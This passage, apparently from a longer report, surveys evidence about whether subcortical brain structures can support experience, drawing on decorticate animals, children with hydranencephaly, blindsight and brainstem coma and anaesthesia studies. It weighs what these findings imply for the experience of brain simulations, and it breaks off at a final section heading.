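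*Affect before diagnosis* describes a class exercise in which Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, had sixteen graduate students watch pairs of rats for half an hour and identify the one without a cortex. One rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old, and the other had undergone a sham operation. Twelve students chose the rat with the intact cortex, mostly because the decorticate rat seemed more engaged and exploratory. Sixteen students are too few to establish that decorticate rats are livelier than normal ones, but the students clearly couldn't tell which rat lacked a cortex.

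Decorticate cats are indistinguishable from other cats for the first month of life. Later they still groom, play, mate and care for kittens, but their social behaviour becomes increasingly unusual. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy can learn to choose the correct arm of a maze by sight. Decorticate cats fly into a rage at things that would barely bother a normal cat. They can show the full display of anger even if the surgeon removes everything in front of the hypothalamus, but not if the cut goes lower, through the brainstem. The hypothalamus lies just below the thalamus and regulates hunger, thirst, sex and aggression. The tissue that matters in these theories includes it, so "midbrain" is a slightly misleading label.

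Coppola reports that rats and cats have surprisingly similar deficits whether they were operated on as newborns or as adults, though those operated on as newborns do better at some things, such as mothering in rats and vision in cats. Those operated on as adults still show fear, anger and curiosity, and some seek out human company, but experimenters mostly reported that signs of joy had disappeared.

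The evidence from monkeys is much poorer. In 1914 Karplus and Kreidl described seven that survived for more than a day after losing both hemispheres in two operations. Only one recovered substantially. One monkey moved around its whole cage and called much as a healthy monkey does, but its face showed almost no expression. Another walked, hopped, scratched itself and startled at another monkey's call, and it was gaining strength when it died of dysentery after 26 days. Autopsies sometimes found remaining scraps of cortex. Travis and Woolsey later removed the neocortex of two adult macaques in stages. One could stand up and walk unaided, though cautiously because it was blind. None of these animals had time to recover fully, and the experimenters mostly recorded movement. This evidence gives only some reason to doubt that an adult primate without a cortex is always unconscious.

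### Merker's theory

Merker begins with the problem that an animal can be thirsty, tired and in danger at the same time, but has only one body and can do only one thing next. It must decide which need is most pressing (motivation), which object to approach or avoid (target selection) and which movement to make (action selection). These choices depend on one another. A thirsty deer might do better to walk to the farther of two pools if a wolf is near the closer one, unless it is too exhausted to get there. A brain that made the three choices separately would often choose badly, so Merker thinks evolution favoured a system that makes them together.

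This is difficult because the relevant signals do not share a spatial frame. The image on the retina shifts whenever the eye moves, signals about the position of a limb do not indicate where the water is, and thirst has no location outside the body. Merker proposes that the brain solves this with a kind of simulation. It places a model of the body inside a model of the world, uses the same spatial coordinates for both, and corrects for the animal's own movements so that the world stays still. The animal's needs then bias the choice among available targets and actions.

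Merker locates the basic version of this simulation in the upper brainstem. The superior colliculus contains stacked maps of visual, auditory and bodily space, with matching points lying above one another. It receives signals about possible actions from the basal ganglia through the substantia nigra, a cluster of cells in the midbrain, and signals about needs from the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, which lies directly beneath the colliculus. Merker adds that the nerve cells that drive the muscles all lie in the midbrain or below. The cortex can influence behaviour only through a narrow neck of tissue in this region, which makes the region a sensible place for a final decision.

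Any spatial map needs an origin, and Merker thinks a point of view comes from the origin of the brain's map. He places it inside the head of the model body, near its eyes. When researchers work out where people seem to be looking from, they find a single point behind the bridge of the nose, which people never see. On Merker's account, to be conscious is to be at that point, with a body around it, a world around the body, and needs that make some things in the world attractive and others frightening. Breathing is his best example. People hardly notice it while the gases in their blood stay within normal limits. They panic when the levels become dangerous, because they may now have to do something, such as clear an airway or climb out of a pit.

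The cortex still has a large role in Merker's theory. "Everything that makes our world rich is a gift of the cortex," he told Scientific American. He can therefore accept most of the evidence for the posterior hot zone, including the patients who lose the ability to see colour or motion, as evidence about what the cortex supplies to the midbrain. He also predicts that the system around the colliculus is involved whenever one conscious content replaces another, even if the eyes stay still. In one brain-imaging study, the colliculus was active when people experienced an illusion and not when the same stimuli failed to produce it. This fits his prediction, but cortical theorists could also explain it, because the cortex sends many signals to the colliculus.

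The last step in Merker's argument is the hardest to accept. He gives good reasons for a brain to build such a simulation, and its layout resembles that of experience, but he does not establish that running it must feel like anything. An engineer could give a robot a map centred on its camera, a battery gauge and a rule for choosing what to do next, and few people would conclude that the robot felt anything. Cortical theories also do not explain why what the brain does is felt.

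### Panksepp, Solms and Damasio on feeling

Merker's theory is mainly about space and action, while Panksepp's starts from emotion. Panksepp held that old circuits below the cortex produce basic feelings such as hunger, pain, lust and the urge to play, through which an animal senses how well it is doing and is driven to act. The cortex, he thought, refines these feelings but does not create them. In support, Coppola cites cases in which doctors provoked extreme emotions in people by stimulating structures beneath the cortex. In one adult, a current in the left substantia nigra brought on major depression. But all these people had a cortex, so the stimulation may have produced the emotions through its effects there.

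Mark Solms gives the periaqueductal grey, working with the arousal system, the central role in consciousness. Sal-Sarria and colleagues, including Solms, point to animals with damage to the periaqueductal grey that remain awake but lose all emotional expression and stare blankly. More extensive damage on both sides removes nearly every behavioural sign of consciousness in several species, and in a few documented human patients. But such damage might only prevent an animal from expressing its feelings, because the periaqueductal grey also drives the behaviour by which observers recognise them.

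Solms thinks researchers made consciousness look more mysterious than it is by concentrating on vision. Much visual processing happens without experience, whereas he takes feelings to be conscious by nature, since an unfelt feeling is hardly a feeling. The point is fair, but it does little to settle whether a laughing child without a cortex has the feeling or only the brain activity and behaviour that normally accompany it.

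Solms also argues that an animal with many competing needs must keep changing their order of priority, and that feelings let it do this in situations for which it has no fixed instinct. Intelligence is a separate matter, and Sal-Sarria and colleagues give the smartphone as an example of a machine that is intelligent but not conscious. By this reasoning, making an artificial system more intelligent would not bring it closer to feeling. It would need competing needs of its own, and some way of registering whether things were going well or badly for it while it decided which need to meet first. That leaves open whether a program can really need anything if nothing happens to it when it fails.

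*The Criticality of Consciousness* contrasts Antonio Damasio's view that feeling is the foundation of experience with Solms's more specific claim that the midbrain is enough for basic consciousness and the cortex is secondary. For Damasio, the first feelings concerned the state of the body, such as hunger, pain and being too cold, and they evolved before the cortex. The cortex maps these feelings again in finer detail and connects them with expectations and other people. His view therefore falls between the cortical and midbrain theories.

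In recent work, Damasio and Singer argue that signals about the body's interior travel slowly, along fibres with little or no insulation, and that chemicals spreading between cells allow neural and non-neural signals to mix. If feeling depends on that mixing, a simulation of neural firing alone may leave out something essential, even if it includes every neuron in the brainstem.

### From behaviour to experience

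The case for experience without a cortex depends on four claims:

1. Some children and animals have no working cortex.
2. Observers are right that they recognise people, enjoy some things, dislike others and sometimes act to get what they want.
3. The surviving parts of their brains are doing what those parts normally do, and have not taken over the work of the cortex.
4. Behaviour of this kind is good evidence of experience.

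If all four are true, the midbrain and its neighbours can probably support experience by themselves. Each of them has critics.

Most children with hydranencephaly keep some cortex, which may produce whatever experience they have. Aleman and Merker reply that this cortex often includes visual areas but hardly ever auditory ones, so children who relied on it should see better than they hear. But most of them hear well and see poorly, as one would expect if they rely on the brainstem, where the pathways for hearing are intact, and if the condition has damaged their optic nerves.

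This reply is strong for hearing but weaker for feeling. The remnants often include orbitofrontal cortex and tissue along the midline of the frontal lobes, areas where stimulation made some surgical patients feel emotions. A working fragment there might affect a child's mood without helping the child hear. Merker answers that the leftover tissue is often scarred and may not be connected to the thalamus. He also cites a girl, filmed by the neurologist Gamper in the 1920s, who smiled as human babies do. After her death, Gamper found no neural tissue above the thalamus, and even her thalamus had not worked. The cortex could not have helped her smile, but a smile is much weaker evidence than the behaviour of Shewmon's four children.

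Parents may also see what they hope to see. Aleman and Merker point out that the caregivers passed up easy chances to exaggerate. For example, 91 per cent said they had never seen the child touch a sore spot, though a parent inclined to embellish could easily have remembered one instance. The caregivers also correctly identified vision as the weaker sense. This suggests that they did not invent behaviour, but they may still have misinterpreted it, because answering "Is your child aware of his/her surroundings?" requires a conclusion as well as an observation. The respondents were volunteers from a support group, and 29 of the children had already died. However, a doctor who sees the child briefly may miss a lot. When caregivers explained how their children distinguished strangers from family, 60 per cent of the written answers described the child withdrawing, freezing or becoming upset with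 strangers.

In a brain that develops without a cortex, lower structures might take on jobs they would never normally have, which would make the children a poor guide to what an ordinary midbrain can do. The best evidence against this objection comes from rats and cats whose cortex was removed in adulthood. They had little opportunity to develop differently, and they still behave in many of the same ways as the children.

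Adult humans are harder to explain, because those who suffer massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically end up in a vegetative state. Merker's answer relies on an experiment by James Sprague in the 1960s. Sprague removed the visual areas from one side of a cat's brain, and the cat behaved as if it were blind to everything on the opposite side. He then removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, and the cat began turning towards moving objects in the blind half again. The first operation had left the colliculus on the damaged side too inhibited to work, and the second relieved that inhibition. So an adult who becomes unresponsive after losing the cortex may have a midbrain that could support experience but has stopped working because of the loss. Coppola adds that such widespread damage usually comes from poisoning or metabolic failure, which can also harm deeper structures.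 Both points are reasonable, but the midbrain theorists most need an adult human who has lost the whole cortex and still responds, and neither point provides one.

### Behaviour without feeling

The two sides differ most on the fourth claim, that the behaviour is good evidence of experience. Much complicated behaviour seems to need no experience, and Merker himself gives one of the best examples. An ant's body can survive without its brain and, with the right stimulation, will carry out many of the ant's complex actions, though these bear no relation to anything at a distance. Hardly anybody thinks the headless ant is conscious. Merker answers that his argument relies on the kind of behaviour, not its complexity. The children turn towards distant sounds, and how they react depends on who is there and what they want, which is the kind of coordination his theory says consciousness provides.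 Someone who doesn't already accept the theory may wonder why that kind of coordination, and not some other, should indicate experience.

Joseph LeDoux's two-system view is a more direct alternative. It holds that circuits beneath the cortex detect threats and trigger freezing, flight and changes in heart rate, but don't produce the feeling of fear, which arises when cortical circuits represent what is happening to the person. If so, a decorticate cat could hiss, arch its back and lash out without feeling angry. The philosopher Matthias Michel similarly argues that unconscious processes drive most behaviour, citing people with blindsight, who respond to things they insist they cannot see.

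LeDoux also distinguishes automatic reactions from instrumental behaviour, in which an animal acts because it has learned what will follow. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Joseph LeDoux’s theories on consciousness and emotions* (2019), he thinks only mammals and birds are capable of instrumental behaviour. The same blog notes that Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt cite numerous studies of instrumental learning in fish, amphibians and reptiles. Merker describes some of the children using switches to start favourite toys, which looks instrumental, and 31 per cent of caregivers reported purposeful use of switches. Nobody seems to have tested whether a child stops pressing when the switch no longer works or the toy has become boring, although such a test would help to distinguish an action from a habit.

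Midbrain theorists can reasonably reply that LeDoux's evidence shows at most that threat responses can occur without feelings in people with a cortex. It does not follow that a child without a cortex responds without feeling, any more than blindsight shows that a normal person sees nothing. Solms told Scientific American that the evidence that these children are not "zombies" is exactly the evidence people have about their dogs and cats. Michel can resist the comparison, because dogs and cats have a cortex and he relies on similarity to the human brain as well as on behaviour. But he would then be assuming that the cortex is the similarity that matters, which midbrain theorists dispute.

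The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes checking whether the children have rapid-eye-movement sleep, the stage most associated with vivid dreams. The mother of one eight-year-old reported that her daughter's eyes do move that way. A commenter objected that a brain could go through the stages of sleep without any experience, which seems right. Michel said he would be "blown away" if a person who had lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex regained it during stimulation beneath the cortex. This test is more promising because that person, unlike the children, could report what had changed.

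Until someone runs such tests, the evidence from these children and animals does not prove that a midbrain can feel, but the possibility is hard to dismiss. Their behaviour is extensive, each of the main alternative explanations accounts for only some of it, and the view that it all happens without feeling rests largely on evidence from people who have a cortex. Consciousness researchers have still paid the children little attention. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* uses an argument based on hydranencephaly as its example of a "cold case", meaning evidence that bears on the theories but that almost nobody has followed up.

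### A model without a cortex

Leaving the cortex out of a brain model would not remove the risk of experience if the model kept the subcortical structures that Merker, Panksepp and Solms consider most important for it. A detailed simulation of a mouse's hypothalamus, midbrain and upper brainstem would contain no cortical neurons, but we still could not be confident that it lacked experience. Proposals to grow human bodies without a cortex face the same problem.

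Removing the superior colliculus as well might not be enough to rule out experience. Merker gives it a central place, but he compares its loss to that of an army's commander, after which the army may fight less well but need not stop fighting. The model would still contain the arousal system and periaqueductal grey, which are enough for experience on Solms's account. To satisfy both accounts, the laboratory would have to leave out the whole group of structures that combine needs, targets and actions, and avoid rebuilding them by accident. Some think that insects feel because part of their brain does a similar job to the midbrain. On that view, a few lines of code that rank a simulated animal's needs and choose its next target could be a step towards restoring the midbrain's function.

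## Blindsight: responding to what one reports not seeing

Unlike children without a cortex, adults who have lost only the primary visual cortex can say whether they see or feel something, and some of them respond to things they say they do not see. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz named this condition blindsight. If the midbrain guides these responses and the patients really see nothing, the midbrain can process vision without producing visual experience, which is a serious problem for the midbrain account.

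### What the patients can do

Each half of the primary visual cortex handles the opposite half of the visual field, so damage on one side leaves a person blind on the other. The best-known blindsight patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at the age of eight. He says he lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. The philosopher Ian Phillips reviews the decades of experiments on him in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*.

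Researchers detect blindsight by making patients guess. In one experiment, a black circle flashed during one of two short periods, and the patient GY had to choose which. At one location he was right 98 per cent of the time but reported being aware of the circle on only 65 per cent of trials. In some conditions he can tell almost without error which way something is moving.

The ability is narrower than it sounds. Weiskrantz's first patient, DB, could tell an X from an O, but not a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he was probably using the tilt of the lines instead of the shape. GY could distinguish a red stimulus from a blue one 92 per cent of the time, but he fell to chance if he opened his eyes only after it had appeared. He seems to detect sudden changes, some of which stand out more than others, rather than the colours themselves.

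The signals could take several routes. Some fibres from the eye run to the superior colliculus, which connects with later visual areas through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Others run to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamus's main relay for vision, which connects mainly to the primary visual cortex but also has some direct connections to those later areas. GY still has the colliculus, the pulvinar and the lateral geniculate nucleus. *Collicular vision guides nonconscious behavior* (2010) presents evidence that the colliculus is essential for turning unseen signals into movements when the primary visual cortex is gone.

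### Matched performance and unmatched reports

Persaud and colleagues (2011) tested whether GY reports awareness less often on his blind side simply because his vision is poorer there. They weakened the stimuli on his good side until he did equally well on both. He still reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and only 3 per cent on the blind side. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, treat this as some of the best evidence that awareness can differ even when performance is equal.

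Persaud and colleagues also asked GY to bet on his answers, since someone who knows he saw something should bet more on being right. In a 2007 experiment he was right 70 per cent of the time but bet optimally only 48 per cent of the time. Phillips objects that GY may just have disliked losing, and that the best strategy was to bet high every time, which takes no insight. In the 2011 experiment GY bet high equally often on his blind and sighted sides, but on the blind side his high bets matched his correct answers less closely. A general dislike of risk can't explain that difference. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall without knowing which answers were right.

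### The case against the midbrain account

In commentaries published with Merker's paper, several neuroscientists cited blindsight as evidence against his view. Schlag argued that the colliculus can't play a major role in adult human consciousness, because these patients lose conscious vision even though their colliculus is intact. Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees added that brain scans show the colliculus responding to moving stimuli on a patient's blind side. In one study its activity also varied with the emotion on faces shown there. They concluded that activity in the colliculus is not enough for awareness, at least after damage to the primary visual cortex.

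Schlag's second point is that if people can discriminate things by sight without experiencing them, a decorticate cat may also lack visual experience when it finds its way through a maze by sight. This weakens the visual evidence for the midbrain account, but not the evidence from the laughter, the play or the reactions to strangers.

Watkins and Rees also cited a patient with the opposite damage, a tumour that had grown into the roof of the midbrain. The patient could still detect single spots of light in a standard test of the visual field. This seems to contradict Merker's prediction that the midbrain takes part whenever one conscious content replaces another. Merker replied that the extent of the damage was unclear, but conceded that the prediction needed refining. Perhaps the midbrain is needed only when several things compete for awareness.

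### Phillips: poor vision and a cautious criterion

Phillips thinks people with blindsight do see, but so poorly and strangely that they usually don't call it seeing. He bases his argument on signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can detect something from how willing they are to report it.

Suppose every trial produces some internal activity, which varies randomly but is higher on average when a stimulus is present. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The person says "yes" only if the activity passes a threshold, called the criterion. The criterion's position, c, is zero halfway between the averages and higher for a more cautious person.

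In one experiment GY's criterion for saying yes was about 1.87, which is very cautious. A person with that criterion and a sensitivity of 1 would say "yes" to only about 9 per cent of the stimuli. If asked which of two periods contained the stimulus, the same person would be right about 76 per cent of the time, because choosing the period with more activity requires no threshold and caution no longer matters. This result looks like blindsight, but it needs only one weak signal, and these figures don't establish whether that signal is conscious. Phillips and Block discuss this as the "problem of the criterion" in a debate on unconscious perception.

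If Phillips is right, patients should report more when the question encourages them to. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked GY to press a button when he saw a bright white stimulus, and he hardly ever pressed it for stimuli on his blind side. When they asked him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of that side.

Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) studied GR, a patient who reported no awareness when she had only two options for reporting her experience. On a four-point scale from "no experience" to "clear experience", she reported vague experiences, and these seemed to account for all her success above chance. GR may have had some intact visual cortex, but another patient, SL, whose damage researchers had mapped carefully, also counted weak experiences as guesses when she had only two options.

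GY's own descriptions are odd but often visual. He has compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background, and to "a mouse under a blanket". Stoerig and Barth found that he could match one moving stimulus on his blind side to a faint moving texture on his good side. Phillips also suggests a social reason for GY's caution about saying he sees. GY has thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and his fame depends on not seeing there. He has flown around the world to take part in experiments, and he reads the papers about himself.

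Phillips also has an answer to the matched-performance experiment. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lamp, and someone who can't see shapes could tell from its colour. They would do equally well but have very different experiences. GY might likewise score the same on both sides while having a much stranger experience on one, and so use a stricter criterion there.

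### Michel and Lau's answer

Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau accept that GY is sometimes aware of something, especially when it moves fast or contrasts strongly with the background. Their argument is about faint, still or slow-moving stimuli. They say a vague sense that something happened can't explain how he tells one feature of these stimuli from another, because that sense doesn't include the feature. They also point out that SL was at chance in four of five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time, so her awareness often didn't help her answer. When Stoerig and Barth tried to find a match for still stimuli, GY called anything visible on his good side "no match at all".

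The two sides also disagree about an odd result with still stimuli. Signal detection theory predicts that sensitivity in the two-period task will be the square root of two times sensitivity in the yes-or-no task. GY's results fitted this prediction for moving stimuli, but for still ones he did worse in the yes-or-no task than his performance in the two-period task predicted. Phillips, following an idea of Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey, thinks GY's criterion drifted from trial to trial, which makes sensitivity look lower in the yes-or-no task only. Michel and Lau reply that the criterion may have drifted *because* he saw nothing. Someone who sees the stimulus can say yes when it appears, whereas someone who doesn't must keep guessing how strong a hunch is enough to say yes.

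They also question the assumption that a criterion only affects what people say. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is around, but people don't experience faint elephants when this happens. So besides a criterion for answering, the brain may have a perceptual criterion, a level of activity below which nothing reaches experience. In one experiment, manipulating the superior colliculus made monkeys more willing to report a target, which suggests that a criterion can shift without a change in deliberate strategy. If brain damage leaves visual activity below the perceptual criterion, patients are correct when they say they don't see the stimulus.

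Phillips makes a good case that a flat denial from GY can't be taken at face value, and his reading seems better for moving stimuli. The dispute remains open for faint, still stimuli. Phillips has to assume experiences that GY denies and, after years of practice, still can't use to tell his good answers from his bad ones, while Michel and Lau have to assume a second criterion that is very hard to distinguish from the first using behavior. The case for unconscious perception doesn't depend on GY alone, because its supporters also rely on many experiments with healthy people, as *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* notes.

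### Merker's options

Merker mainly replies that GY does see. He relies on the same matching experiment as Phillips and concludes that spoken reports are no "gold standard" for awareness. He also suggests that the activity in GY's colliculus may *be* the visual percept. Before the commentaries appeared, he had proposed that a midbrain without a cortex would experience only spots of movement against featureless noise, which is similar to GY's description of a mouse under a blanket.

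The resemblance is suggestive, but GY still has most of his visual cortex. The areas that respond to motion can receive signals that bypass the primary visual cortex, and these areas, rather than the midbrain, could produce the shadowy movement he reports. If Phillips and Merker are right that GY sees, blindsight is no longer evidence against the midbrain account, but it doesn't support that account either.

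Merker also explains why people with a cortex might not notice any midbrain experience. He imagines projecting the midbrain's crude picture on top of the cortex's detailed one, where it would add almost nothing and might go undetected. This explanation works less well for a blind field, where there is no detailed picture to hide the crude one. Merker could answer that attention goes to the richest information available, which for GY is on his sighted side. Phillips similarly suggests that GY may sometimes notice a vague event and attribute it to his sighted side.

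### People who have lost a hemisphere

A better test of the colliculus needs patients with no visual cortex left on the damaged side. Georgy, Celeghin and colleagues tested two such patients, DR and SE, in *The superior colliculus is sensitive to gestalt-like stimulus configuration in hemispherectomy patients* (2016). Surgeons had treated DR's epilepsy by removing much of her right hemisphere and disconnecting the remaining cortex. SE had lost the temporal, parietal and occipital cortex on the right but kept the front of the frontal lobe. In both patients, the colliculus was the only structure on that side that still received signals from the eye.

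DR and SE pressed a key as fast as they could when black dots appeared for 80 milliseconds, either on the sighted side only or on both sides. Both patients were faster when dots also appeared on the blind side. Four dots there sped them up further if they formed a square, a rectangle or a diamond, but not if they formed a random pattern. Georgy and colleagues conclude that the colliculus on the damaged side was responsible and call the effect nonconscious.

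This study is small, with two patients and 28 trials per condition, but it avoids one weakness of the work on GY, because later visual areas on the damaged side could not have helped. It also falls outside Phillips's argument, which concerns deliberate choices about a stimulus and explicitly excludes this kind of indirect speeding-up. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the colliculus can influence behaviour without the person noticing, but weaker evidence that nothing in the colliculus is felt, because the task measured speed, not experience, and the patients' blindness had been established by a test that also depends on their reports.

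### What a denial can and can't establish

When GY says he saw nothing, he may have had no experience, or he may have had one too faint or strange for him to count. It is also possible that an early stage of processing in his brain had an experience of its own. Signals must reach the systems for memory, judgement and speech before he can report anything. If the early stage passed on only enough to influence a guess or speed up a hand movement, he would sincerely deny seeing anything. His denial would be true of the person speaking, but it would not show whether the early stage had an experience.

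Better questions and finer scales can help separate the first two possibilities, but not rule out the third. No-report experiments have the same problem, because researchers first check the signs of seeing they rely on against people's reports.

This defence of the midbrain would also allow hidden experience in the retina or the spinal cord, since nobody can question those separately either. A midbrain theorist therefore needs an independent reason to single out the midbrain, such as Merker's theory or the behaviour of children without a cortex. Anyone who finds those reasons weak can reasonably take blindsight as some evidence that collicular vision is unfelt.

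### Models of the colliculus and the visual cortex

Blindsight gives a laboratory some reason to worry less about a model of the superior colliculus alone, but it can't rule out experience in the model by itself. A model of only the colliculus's upper layers, which are mainly visual, would lack most of the mechanism Merker proposes, because that lies mostly in the deeper layers. It would also fall well short of the brainstem in Birch's rule for lab-grown tissue, which has to regulate arousal and produce cycles of sleep and waking. Experience would be harder to rule out in a model that added the deeper layers and their inputs. Running that model in silicon would not reassure Merker, who holds that the format of the process matters and not the material.

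Blindsight gives less reason to think that a model of the visual cortex would lack experience. Victor Lamme takes blindsight as evidence that visual awareness depends on feedback to the primary visual cortex. If he is right, a model that includes this area and its feedback contains the process whose loss makes patients say they are blind. This doesn't show that the process is enough for experience on its own, because damage to the primary visual cortex also deprives later areas of most of their input. But a model of only the later areas would not clearly lack experience, because those areas may be what lets GY see his shadows.

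A model of the visual cortex has no way to report experience, so its lack of reports is even weaker evidence against experience than GY's denials are. Adding a program that reads the model's activity and prints "nothing seen" wouldn't help, because the message would depend on how someone had built or trained the program.

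## Coma and anaesthesia: what the brainstem contributes

A person in a coma cannot be woken, shows no awareness and makes only reflex movements. A stroke in the upper brainstem can cause a coma even if it leaves the whole cortex intact. In rats, a tiny dose of anaesthetic in roughly the same place has a similar effect. Midbrain theorists count these findings among their best evidence. Cortical theorists accept the findings but conclude only that the cortex needs something to switch it on.

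### Strokes that cause coma

Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, mapped the damage in 47 patients with brainstem strokes. Nine were in a coma. Of the other 38, 29 had no damage to the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem, and nine had a very small patch of damage on one side of it. The damage affected both sides in seven of the nine comatose patients. Five of the nine had damage in the upper pons and midbrain, and the other four had damage in the pons alone, just below the midbrain.

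Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with 24 that had not. Coma was associated with damage to one small area high in the pons, towards the back and side. Ten of the 12 coma injuries included this area, compared with one of the other 24, according to the hospital press release in Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the 'Seat of Human Consciousness'*. In healthy people, activity there was linked to activity in two parts of the cortex outside the posterior hot zone, the anterior insula and the front of the anterior cingulate. Boly and colleagues point out that people who have lost the insula on both sides are still conscious, so at least that part of the network isn't essential for experience.

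The patients with damage only in the pons are a problem for a simple midbrain account, because they were in a coma even though the stroke had spared the midbrain. Merker could reply that the midbrain also needs arousing input from lower in the brainstem, but then his theory too would have part of the brainstem supporting consciousness without producing it. These patients are easier for Solms to explain, since he already includes the arousal system in what produces feeling.

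*Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke* covers 476 patients with strokes in any part of the brain, 52 of them comatose. Coma occurred with damage to both the brainstem and the thalamus, and even extensive cortical damage did not cause it without damage to both. This seems hard to reconcile with coma caused by damage to the pons alone. The pattern may arise because the brainstem and thalamus both depend heavily on the basilar artery, so a blockage there often damages both even if damage to only one causes the coma.

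### The arousal system

In the 1930s Frédéric Bremer cut through the brainstems of cats to find out what keeps the cortex awake. When he cut through the midbrain, the cortex produced the slow waves of sleep, but when he cut between the brain and the spinal cord, it went on sleeping and waking as usual. He inferred that the cortex needs a stream of sensory signals to stay awake.

Later experimenters tested Bremer's idea by moving the cut, as Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022) recount in *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*. A cut just in front of the roots of the trigeminal nerve, which carries sensation from the face, caused coma, and a cut just behind them did not. That seemed to support Bremer, but an angled cut that removed the nerve's input while sparing more of the upper pons did not cause coma either. The cats therefore needed a small part of the pons, rather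 than sensation from the face, to avoid coma.

In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun showed that stimulating the core of the brainstem produced the cortical rhythms of wakefulness in cats. The cells involved are very varied, although the name they gave the pathway, the ascending reticular activating system, suggests a single network. The locus coeruleus supplies noradrenaline, the raphe nuclei supply serotonin, other groups supply acetylcholine, and cells in the hypothalamus add histamine and orexin. One route to the cortex runs through the thalamus and another through the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain, a region near the base of the frontal lobes. Grady and colleagues conclude that no single one of these chemicals is necessary for wakefulness. Saper and Fuller (2017), in *Wake-Sleep Circuitry*, give the main role to two faster chemical messengers, glutamate and GABA, and treat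 most of the others as adjusting their effects.

In 2011 Patrick Fuller and colleagues compared the two routes in rats. After they destroyed almost the entire thalamus, the rats still slept and woke for normal lengths of time. When they injected a toxin around the parabrachial nucleus, in the part of the pons that Fischer's group later identified in people, the rats became comatose. Large injections in the basal forebrain also caused coma, after about a week. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of Disorders of Consciousness and Potential Therapeutic Targets* accordingly treats the path from the parabrachial area to the basal forebrain as the core of the arousal system.

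Grady and colleagues are more doubtful. The toxin killed many kinds of cell around the injection. Other researchers, studying taste and breathing, have destroyed the parabrachial nucleus on both sides without reporting any coma. When another team stopped cells in this area from releasing glutamate, the animals' ordinary wakefulness hardly changed. The region matters, but nobody has identified which cells an animal needs to stay awake.

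The evidence about the thalamus is clearer, at least for wakefulness. In an earlier experiment, cats that had lost all of the thalamus except the visual relay were awake and moving within three days, although their cortical rhythms took ten days to look normal. Being awake isn't the same as having experience, so these results don't refute the thalamocortical account.

### A switch for anaesthesia

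Marshall Devor's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem thinks that some general anaesthetics act mainly on a few cells in the brainstem. Anaesthetists commonly assume instead that these drugs dampen activity throughout the brain until the cortex can no longer sustain experience. To find the brainstem cells, the group injected pentobarbital, a barbiturate, at one point after another throughout the rat brain.

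*From molecule to oblivion* (Baron and Devor, 2023) describes one small site on each side of the brainstem, the mesopontine tegmental anaesthesia area (MPTA), where injecting an anaesthetic made rats go limp and stop responding to painful stimuli. The effect began within a minute or two and lasted tens of minutes. A dose of ten billionths of a litre was enough, and it reached at most about 1,900 neurons. Injections less than a millimetre off target had no effect, and neither did the same dose in the bloodstream.

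Devor's group found that those neurons do not produce consciousness. When the researchers silenced the MPTA with a local anaesthetic, or destroyed it, the rats did not fall into a coma. Rats without it slept less than usual. The group's explanation is that pentobarbital suppresses cells that normally inhibit a second set of cells, which then fires and shuts down activity elsewhere. The researchers tested this by giving the second set engineered receptors, so that a drug with little other effect could excite or inhibit them. Exciting the cells anaesthetised the rats, while inhibiting them had no obvious effect.

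The MPTA therefore looks like an off switch. Rats without it needed nearly lethal doses of pentobarbital or propofol before they lost the reflex that turns them upright, but ketamine worked as usual. Two other laboratories have reproduced the result with barbiturates, but one of them could not reproduce it with propofol.

The limp rats may still have felt something. Their cortical rhythms alternated between patterns like those of deep sleep and those of rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. People woken from REM sleep report a dream about 95 per cent of the time, so an unresponsive rat with similar rhythms could be dreaming.

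### Devor's brainstem theory

Devor thinks the cortex sends information down to the brainstem, where experience arises. This reverses an ordinary account of arousal, in which the brainstem sends signals up to the cortex and experience arises in the cortex. In *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem rather than in the cerebral cortex?* (2022), Baron and Devor argue that an older structure beneath the cortex was already generating experience when the cortex expanded, and that the cortex evolved to supply it with better information.

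Their main evidence comes from pain. Surgeons who stimulate the cortex almost never cause pain, and people with epilepsy rarely feel pain as a seizure begins. Baron and Devor think the effects of cortical damage support the same conclusion. In *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, Baron, Minert and Devor (2025) add an argument from evolution. Recognising an object by sight takes a lot of computation, but the pain signal to fight or flee is available at the first connection inside the central nervous system. They propose that raw experience began with pain, long before a cortex evolved to elaborate it.

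Devor and colleagues published the "Brainstem Theory of Consciousness" in August 2026. A summary on the medical education site Omnicuris presents it as a theory of all raw experience, with pain as the model case. The summary contrasts the cortex, where stimulation rarely hurts, with the periaqueductal grey, where it reliably causes distress. But a signal that starts in the periaqueductal grey can travel to the cortex, a problem Freeman and colleagues raised about stimulation in general. Cortical stimulation may also fail to cause pain because the current is too crude to imitate normal activity, which is the same explanation as for the lack of effect when much of the prefrontal cortex is stimulated.

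The MPTA gives this theory little support. In the group's own model, the MPTA probably removes consciousness through pathways that rise to the thalamus, the basal forebrain and a neighbouring relay, and suppress the cortex from there. A cortical theorist could accept that model unchanged. Baron and Devor themselves say that the MPTA is not the "center of consciousness", and *Searching in the wrong place*, a related commentary, calls the proposed generator "still-enigmatic".

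### Power supply or part of the experience

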